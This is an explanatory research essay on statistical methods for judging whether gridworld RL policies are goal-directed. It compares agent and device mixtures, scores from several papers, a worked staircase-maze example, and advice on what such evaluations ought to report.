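The method of Orseau and colleagues compares two families of explanations. In one, the system is a device that reacts to its immediate surroundings, and in the other, it is an agent that acts to reach a goal. They test the method on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves one square at a time.

A device observes only what is in the square it faces, in the direction of its last move: a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons. With four possible last moves, that makes 24 contexts. The device mixture averages over every possible table of action probabilities for these contexts. If the triangle visits context *c* a total of *T*(*c*) times and takes action *i* on *T*(*c*, *i*) of those visits, the mixture gives the run the probability

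M_device = ∏ 3! × *T*(*c*, 1)! × *T*(*c*, 2)! × *T*(*c*, 3)! × *T*(*c*, 4)! / (*T*(*c*) + 3)!

where the product runs over the contexts. In effect, the mixture learns the triangle's habits during the run. In a new context it gives each action a probability of 1/4. If the triangle turns left there, the probability of "left" on the next visit rises to 2/5, then to 3/6 and 4/7. Repetitive runs therefore score well.

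The agent mixture has four possible goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, a standard algorithm works out the best actions in every square. The agent takes a best action with probability 1 − *ε* and some other action with probability *ε*. Averaging over all values of *ε* from 0 to 1 gives a run of *T* steps, *T*⁺ of them best actions, the probability

*B* / ((*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *T*⁺)),

where C(*T*, *T*⁺) is the number of ways to choose *T*⁺ steps out of *T*. *B* allows for ties. It is a product with one factor per step: 1 divided by the number of best actions if the agent took one of them, and 1 divided by the number of other actions if it didn't. M_agent is the average over the four goals.

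Orseau and colleagues give the two families equal prior probability, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | run) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Each result is a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the run's probability. Lower values are better, and a difference of 2.2 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1.

| Run | Device | Agent | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 290 million to 1 |
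| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 110 billion to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Changing balloons on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

(The odds follow from the likelihoods. For the wall-following run, the posterior that Orseau and colleagues print implies only about 30 million to 1, but it favours the device either way.)

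The clumsy route to the balloon is strong evidence for an agent because the balloon was hard to reach, and a device would have been unlikely to get there. This is useful for testing small policies, which may pursue a location without taking the shortest route.

In the run that changes balloons, the verdict depends on which agents the mixture includes. With a single fixed goal per run, the agent mixture scores 92.14, which is worse than the device. It scores better than the device only because Orseau and colleagues used a version that lets the goal change during the run.

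For the random run, the formula gives a 92% probability of a device, even though neither family describes the run. Guessing each action with probability 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either family. An experimenter should therefore include random guessing as a third candidate.

### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues use this method to decide whether a policy that earns little reward still counts as goal-directed. They count it as goal-directed if the agent mixture gives its runs a higher probability, on average, than the device mixture does. They checked this criterion on a 20 by 20 grid with four kinds of run.

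| Run | Agent | Device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method separated the misgeneralizing runs from the capability failures, as intended. But no trained network produced these runs. According to the paper's appendix, a program generated them by rule. A misgeneralizing run takes the shortest path from a random square to the old goal position. A capability failure moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the trained route, which it then follows to the end. (Guessing would score 69.3 over 50 steps, so "device" again seems to win without predicting anything.)

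The check shows that the formula recognizes shortest paths to a fixed square. It doesn't show that the CoinRun or maze agents would get the same verdict, because Langosco and colleagues didn't score those agents' runs. They also warn that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

### Adding "right if free, otherwise up" as a device

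The verdict also depends on which devices the agent is compared with. In the appendix to Langosco and colleagues' paper, a device gets as input only the type of the adjacent square in the direction of its last action. After a step up, it has information about the square above but not the one to its right, so it can't follow the rule "right if free, otherwise up". At best it could press "right" after every step up, wasting a move whenever a wall was there. The comparison therefore leaves out that rule, which is the most serious alternative to the explanation that the agent is pursuing the corner.

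A small example shows how much this matters. A corridor climbs through the 7 by 7 grid like a staircase, from (1,1) to (7,7), going two squares up, two right, and so on. There is a one-square dead end at (1,4) and another at (3,6), each directly above a corner where the route turns right. All other squares are walls, which leaves 15 free squares. The agent walks from (1,1) to (7,7) in 12 moves without a mistake. With the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, and every free square as a possible goal, the scores are:

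| Description | Probability of the run | Negative log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Agent mixture, 15 goals | 1 in 190 | 5.2 |
| Device mixture, sees only the square ahead | 1 in 1.8 million | 14.4 |
| "Right if free, otherwise up" | 1 in 13 | 2.6 |

Without the extra rule, the agent is favored by more than 9,000 to 1. The devices do badly because the square ahead of them is empty at (1,3) and (3,5), just as it is halfway up each climb, and they can't detect that the way to the right has opened.

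The extra rule and the goal (7,7) both predict all 12 moves, and more runs from (1,1) would not separate them, so the verdict now depends on the priors. The goal (7,7) has a fifteenth of the agent family's prior. The odds favor the device by about 7 to 1 if the rule gets half of the device family's prior, and the agent by about 7 to 1 if the rule gets a hundredth.

Starting the agent in the dead end at (1,4) instead would distinguish the two explanations. An agent pursuing (7,7) would step down first, while one following the rule would push up against the wall. If the agent steps down and continues to (7,7), the run favours the pursued location by 33 to 1, even though the rule correctly predicts the other ten moves.

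Suppose instead that the agent pushes up against the wall for 11 moves. The formula now favours the rule by 3¹¹, or about 177,000, to 1. This greatly overstates the evidence, because a memoryless policy receives the same image each time and the formula counts its one response 11 times. The odds are only 3 to 1 if that response is counted once. When scoring a memoryless policy, the experimenter should count each image once.

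Langosco and colleagues generated runs that began at random squares, so many of them must have included moves left or down, unless the old goal was in the top right corner. The extra rule would have predicted those runs poorly. It would be a much stronger rival explanation for runs from the trained maze agent, which always started at the bottom left.

### Later measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues use a single score instead of comparing two families. The score measures how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does. They start with a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each level of success, they construct the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice, this policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × expected utility), where *β* sets how strongly it favours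 the better action. The score is the average log probability that the best-fitting of these policies gives to the observed actions, minus the average for random guessing.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting *β* is ln 2, which predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because *β* can be negative, so an experimenter also needs to check the sign of *β*.

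The score depends heavily on where the runs come from. In the open 7 by 7 grid, an agent that always presses "right" and one that pursues (7,4) take the same six moves from (1,4). If the run ends there, both get the maximum score for the goal (7,4), which is 6 × ln 4 = 8.3. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour on a given distribution of situations. They suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from ones that merely coincide with them. They leave this to future work, but distinguishing levels provide such changes.

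Every policy trivially maximizes some utility function defined over its own actions, so the function should depend on something else, such as the agent's position. Even then, an agent that always moves right will score highly on a utility function that rewards higher column numbers.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera compare two ways of producing a policy. One picks its actions at random, and the other picks a random reward function and finds a near-optimal policy for it. They define goal-directedness as the probability of getting the policy by the reward-based method divided by the probability of getting it by the random one. A classifier trained on examples of both can estimate this ratio. If it gives the policy a 90% chance of having come from a reward function, and both kinds were equally common in training, the estimated ratio is 9.

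They trained such classifiers on about 10,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 4 actions each. The most useful clue was whether the policy ever chose to stay in place, which random policies do more often.

That clue would help little here. In the open 7 by 7 grid, a random policy pushes against an outer wall, and so stays put, in 7 of the 49 squares on average. The policy that always presses "right" also stays put in 7. But the rule "right if free, otherwise up" stays put only in (7,7), as does a policy that goes to (7,7) and remains there. The ratio also measures only whether a policy looks like the product of some reward function, not which one.

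### Trying the scoring on known cases

Before scoring a trained policy, it makes sense to check that the method can identify policies whose rules the experimenter already knows. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) simulate data from each candidate model of human choices and check that the scoring picks out the model that produced the data. They do this before scoring real participants. Running the same check on the planned levels would show in advance whether two explanations are too similar to tell apart.

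A scripted movement rule and a scripted route planner are obvious test cases, but a trained policy with readable rules would be more realistic. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes one that is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. It was trained in a small grid with lava in a fixed place and the goal always in the top right corner. The policy solved the training task but got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. An experimenter could score its runs and compare the verdict with the tree's rules.

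The model of a location-seeker needs the same care. If the modelled seeker always takes the shortest route, a policy that pursues the location but handles walls badly will score poorly. *GRAIL* (Elhadad and Meneguzzi, 2026) instead learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from examples of the behaviour, including its flaws, and scores new runs against each learned policy. When the behaviour had a systematic bias, its accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) was more than 0.5 higher than that of methods that assume optimal behaviour. For the maze, the experimenter could train comparison policies that have to reach the corner from everywhere, and base the model on their typical mistakes.

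### Limits on inferring goals from behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour in one environment may not be enough to predict its choices in another. They assume the agent is competent and chooses actions using a model of the world. In their example, an AI system has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit everything the system has seen but lead to opposite treatment choices, and its past behaviour doesn't show which model it uses.

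If observers know that the environment has changed, but not how, they can't rule out any decision. Behaviour in several different environments narrows the possibilities. An agent that has learned a proxy for its reward is harder to predict. Observers can use its past behaviour to rule out choices in the new environment only if they know something about how the proxy relates to the reward.

This is a strong argument against judging a policy by its training runs. It is less of a problem for small frozen policies, because an experimenter can run them in the new environment and see what they do. But a verdict based on dead ends and far-side starts is still weak evidence about how a policy would behave in very different layouts.

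*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm for recovering an agent's model of its environment from its policy, provided the agent can pursue many different goals that take several steps. The algorithm's guarantee is trivial for goals that take one step. The CoinRun and maze policies don't take a goal as an input, so the algorithm can't be applied to them directly.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that no measure can show objectively that a system is goal-directed, because every measure shows only how well some model fits the system. Several of their examples use a mouse in a grid. If the grid has no cheese, moving at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that moves at random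 looks just like one that seeks the black hole.

MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero when the mouse can't affect the outcome, which seems right for the missing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that all behaviour then counts as equally goal-directed. This is true, but a score of zero is best read as an absence of evidence. The black hole is a useful warning about layouts that lead almost any policy to the corner. Running a random policy on the same layouts would show which ones do this.

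Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how to tell one goal from a more specific version of it, such as wanting cheese from wanting this piece of cheese. For locations, the equivalent is telling the corner square from the 5 by 5 region around it. No experiment can rule out every refinement of a goal, but an experimenter can separate any two that predict different actions on some level. Their conclusion therefore seems right about goals in general, but an experimenter who specifies both a pursued corner and a movement rule can still determine which better predicts a policy's actions on a given set of levels.

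### What to report

A reader can judge such a comparison only if the report includes the rival explanations, their priors and the allowance for mistakes. It should also cover the following:

- Capability controls. For every failed test, report whether the policy could make the same journey when the reward object was at the end of it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the share of optimal moves fell steadily as grids grew larger and walls denser, although the goal never changed.
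- A target-blind baseline, which is how often a policy that ignores the target would touch it by accident. In CoinRun this was more than half the time. Policies that ignore a lot can do surprisingly well. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a walking controller that repeats a fixed rhythm without sensing anything, yet is competitive with trained policies on standard benchmarks. For an old location with no object in it, the comparison policy suggested for shortcut tests, trained with the reward somewhere else, can serve as the baseline.
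- Several training seeds, with the result for each. If all of five trained policies pursue the corner, the training procedure might still produce such policies only 55% of the time (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A thousand more runs of the same five policies wouldn't improve that figure.
- Layouts as the unit of analysis. Suppose a policy reaches the old location in 80% of 1,000 runs, made up of 50 runs on each of 20 layouts. If the runs on each layout all end the same way, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent would give 2.5 points.
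- Mixed outcomes, including "none of these". Brown and Young judge their predictions against the full distribution of outcomes. Pooling everything into one verdict can hide a mixture. If a policy retreats from 60 dead ends out of 100 and pushes against the wall in the other 40, the odds of 9 to 1 per layout multiply to 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, to 1 in favour of a pursued location. That description is still wrong for 40% of the layouts, so the report should give the count for each explanation alongside the combined odds.
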